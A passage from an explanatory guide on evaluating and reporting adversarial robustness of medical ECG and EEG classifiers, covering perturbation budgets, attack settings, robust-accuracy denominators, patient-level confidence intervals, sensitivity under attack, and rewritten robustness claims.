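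| Largest change per sample, in standard deviations | If σ is 20 µV | If σ is 60 µV | Lowest possible SPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 µV | 0.6 µV | 40 dB |
| 0.1 | 2 µV | 6 µV | 20 dB |
| 0.25 | 5 µV | 15 µV | 12 dB |
| 1.0 | 20 µV | 60 µV | 0 dB |

If the software standardises each recording separately, the same perturbation budget allows three times as much voltage in a recording whose standard deviation (σ) is three times as large. A claim should therefore give the range of σ in the test data or set the budget in microvolts.

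Multiplying by σ also converts an L2 budget to physical units, but the reader needs the number of samples to work out the typical change per sample. In an EEG trial of 22,000 samples with a standard deviation of 10 µV, Bindra's budget of 0.25 would allow a change of 2.5 µV per sample as an L-infinity limit, but only about 0.017 µV as an L2 limit spread evenly. A 10-bit digitiser with a range of 100 µV has steps of about 0.1 µV, so most stored samples would not change if the smaller perturbation were introduced at the electrodes.

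Reporting robustness at a single perturbation budget is rarely enough. A manufacturer may report results only at 10 µV for a classifier that fails completely at 12 µV. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against budget, up to the point where every attack succeeds.

### What the attack tried

"Tested with PGD" doesn't specify the number of steps, which could be five or 5,000. Carlini and colleagues report that an attack's settings can change its success rate by orders of magnitude, and ask researchers to state all of them, especially the number of steps. They suggest doubling that number to check whether the search stopped too early, which it did if more attacks then succeed. They also advise starting from random points, and mention that earlier work found at least 10 starts effective.

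Few real attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low step count makes the test easier to pass without describing a plausible attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* similarly argues that a defence is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds rather than one. A limit on queries can describe a plausible attacker if it comes from the attacker's access. The label-only ECG search by Lam and colleagues would have taken almost 11 days through the electrodes, so a claim about that route could reasonably cap the number of queries, if it stated the cap.

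Standard sets of attacks make results easier to compare. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that each search has run long enough. Three of the four use gradients. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had seemed reliable did significantly worse under AutoAttack. But attacks with fixed settings can't adapt to an unusual defence, so a claim about a defended classifier needs an adaptive attack as well. Results also depend on the software, because two implementations of "PGD" may not be equally effective. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to rank implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions.

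A tester who runs several attacks should combine the results recording by recording. Suppose PGD changes the labels of 50 out of 100 correctly classified recordings, and a label-only search changes 40, including 25 that PGD did not change. PGD alone leaves 50 recordings correct and the search alone leaves 60, but an attacker who can try both leaves only 25. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result, but the tester should still report the combined figure.

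"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (2019) warns against treating its checklist as a test that a defence passes or fails. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not. A robustness claim should also be dated, because a later attack can lower the figure. If a developer reported 99% and later work reduced it to 80%, anyone citing the defence should give 80%.

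### Denominators

The 23.4% for classifier A comes from assuming a clean accuracy of 0.90 and an attack that changes the label of 74% of the correctly classified recordings, the success rate that Han and colleagues reported for their smooth ECG attack. Of 1,000 recordings, the classifier gets 900 right, the attack flips 666 of those, and 234 remain:

0.90 × (1 − 0.74) = 0.234.

Subtracting the 74% attack success rate from 100% gives 26%, the share of the 900 initially correct recordings that remain correct under attack. Robust accuracy also counts the 100 recordings that were wrong before the attack, so it is 234 out of 1,000, or 0.234. This figure assumes that every failed attack leaves the correct label in place. If the attacker wanted "normal" and got "noisy", the attack failed but the label is still wrong, so robust accuracy would be lower.

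Ranking two classifiers by attack success rate alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose that classifier B has a clean accuracy of 0.60 and the same attack flips 70% of its correct answers. B's attack success rate is lower than A's, but so is its robust accuracy, at 0.18.

Published papers calculate "robust accuracy" over either the whole test set or only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* defines it as accuracy on the whole test set under a PGD attack with a fixed number of steps. Chang and colleagues attacked a model that matches medical images with text, and reported a robust accuracy of 0.05 under untargeted PGD on 100 images that the model had already classified correctly. If the model's clean accuracy were 0.80, its robust accuracy over all images would be 0.04. The two figures are close only because the attack succeeded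 on almost every image. If the model had still classified half of the 100 images correctly under attack, the figures would be 0.50 and 0.40.

For attacks with no size limit, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median change needed to alter the label, rather than a success rate.

### Intervals by patient

Suppose that a tester attacks 100 recordings from 100 patients and never succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that to 0.05 gives

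p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

A true success rate of about 3% is therefore still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 1% would take 299 failed attacks in a row. A hundred random starts on one recording don't count as 100 attempts, because they show only how hard the tester tried on that recording. The 3% applies only to the attack that the tester ran, and no statistical interval accounts for the possibility that a better attack might succeed on all 100 recordings.

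Recordings from one patient aren't independent either. They share the same heart, and often the same device, so if an attack works on one it will probably work on the others. A common correction divides the number of recordings by

1 + (m − 1) · r,

where m is the number of recordings per patient and r is the correlation between outcomes within a patient. If the 100 recordings came from 20 patients, five each, and r were 0.5, the divisor would be 3. The data would be worth about 33 independent recordings, and the upper limit would rise from 3% to roughly 9%. If all five recordings from a patient always had the same outcome, only the 20 patients would count, and the limit would be about 14%.

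When some attacks succeed and others fail, a tester can calculate the interval with a bootstrap over patients. A program draws patients at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the recordings from each patient it draws, and recalculates the result thousands of times. (This method fails when no attack succeeded, since every draw then gives zero and the interval has no width.)

At a budget of 0.25, EEGNet lost 25.7 percentage points of accuracy. Bindra used a bootstrap over the nine people in the EEG study to calculate an interval of 22.4 to 29.6 points. A bootstrap over so few people tends to give too narrow an interval. A standard t interval, calculated from the reported spread between people, is wider, at about 21 to 30 points.

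The same calculation for EEGNet's accuracy without an attack gives a much wider interval, from about 47% to 72%. This clean accuracy varied greatly among the nine people, but the accuracy lost to the attack varied less, so the loss is estimated more precisely. If each person had supplied 300 trials and someone had treated all 2,700 as independent, the interval for clean accuracy would have been less than 2 points either side of the average, instead of about 13.

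### Rare diseases

Accuracy can stay high during a successful attack when few patients have the disease. For example, a classifier might screen 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. It detects 90% of the ill patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the healthy ones (its specificity). The table adds two attacks, one that hides disease in 80 of the 90 patients the classifier would have detected and one that makes healthy patients look ill.

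| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 95% | 95.0% | 15% |
| Attack that hides disease | 10% | 95% | 94.2% | 2% |
| Attack that causes false alarms | 90% | 50% | 50.4% | 2% |

The first attack makes the classifier nearly useless for screening but lowers its accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. The result of an untargeted attack on everyone would mostly measure false alarms, because 99% of patients are healthy. A claim should therefore report sensitivity and specificity under attack separately and state the attacker's goal for each. For a seizure detector, which monitors continuously, Mohammadi and Zarei report false alarms per day instead of specificity. Hospital wards can interpret this rate more easily.

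The width of the confidence interval for sensitivity depends on the number of ill patients, not the size of the whole test set. Han and colleagues tested about 850 recordings, but only about 76 showed fibrillation if their split kept the original proportions. With 76 independent recordings, a sensitivity of 50% has a confidence interval of about 11 percentage points either side.

### Four weak claims, rewritten

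**"Robust to attacks", after noise tests only.** A developer who had run only the white-noise part of the tests by Mohammadi and Zarei could write:

White noise as strong as the signal, added before preprocessing, reduced detected seizures from 195 to 121 out of about 340, and false alarms from 16.7 to 1.5 per day. The tests included no deliberately chosen changes to the input.

Tests with random noise can't replace an adversarial attack. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker may be able to search for one directly.

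**"Robust to poisoning", after someone altered test inputs.** Altering the inputs of a finished model is evasion, so the corrected claim changes the name of the attack:

> Version 2.1, with fixed weights, correctly labelled 234 of 1,000 recordings under the evasion attack described above. The test did not cover changes to the training data.

To support a claim about poisoning, the manufacturer would have to train the model on poisoned data and state how much it used. For a backdoor, it would also have to report results with and without the trigger, as Meng and colleagues did for EEG.

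**"Secure", after one gradient attack.** The title that Chowdhury and Hossain chose, *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, claims more than their FGSM results support. A narrower claim would be:

> Average accuracy was 88.21% without an attack and 100.00% under a one-step FGSM attack that changed each spectrogram pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results include no iterative, black-box or adaptive attacks.

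Readers can see the implausible rise in accuracy under attack if the clean and attacked accuracies are reported together, whereas the word "secure" would hide it. Carlini and colleagues say that FGSM's inventors never meant it as a strong test and that nobody should use it as the only one. "Secure" is also too broad a claim for any test of a classifier alone, because it suggests that the manufacturer has dealt with things like encryption and access to stored files.

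**"Certified", without a radius or a unit.** For an invented ECG classifier that uses randomised smoothing and divides every recording by a fixed 0.2 mV, a complete version might be:

> For 620 of 1,000 test recordings, the classifier gives the correct label, and no perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 0.58 standardised units (0.12 mV before standardisation) can change that label. Each recording's certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

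Stating the number of certified recordings matters because smoothing typically certifies only some of the test samples, as Vassilev and colleagues note. The confidence level applies to each recording separately, so about one in 1,000 certificates could be wrong. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs generally cover only the specific inputs that were checked. The 620 certificates therefore don't extend to future patients, whose recordings each need a new calculation.

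### Medical reporting guidelines

Medical journals often ask authors to follow a reporting guideline, a checklist of what a paper should contain. TRIPOD covers studies of prediction models, and CONSORT-AI covers clinical trials of AI systems. Chang and colleagues wrote that neither required a security analysis of the model and suggested adding security and privacy evaluations to guidelines such as CONSORT-AI.

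Their statement mentions TRIPOD, not TRIPOD+AI, the version for machine learning, and it can't cover later revisions. Authors should therefore check the current TRIPOD+AI and CONSORT-AI checklists before repeating it.

Authors can report an attack test even if no checklist requires it. Mohammadi and Zarei's software comes with a template for describing the model and a reproducibility checklist, and it records the settings of each test beside its results. In a clinical trial, the attack test would normally be a separate laboratory experiment on stored recordings, since researchers could hardly falsify the measurements that guide a patient's care. The trial report would then need to state whether the laboratory attacked the same version of the classifier that the patients' doctors used.
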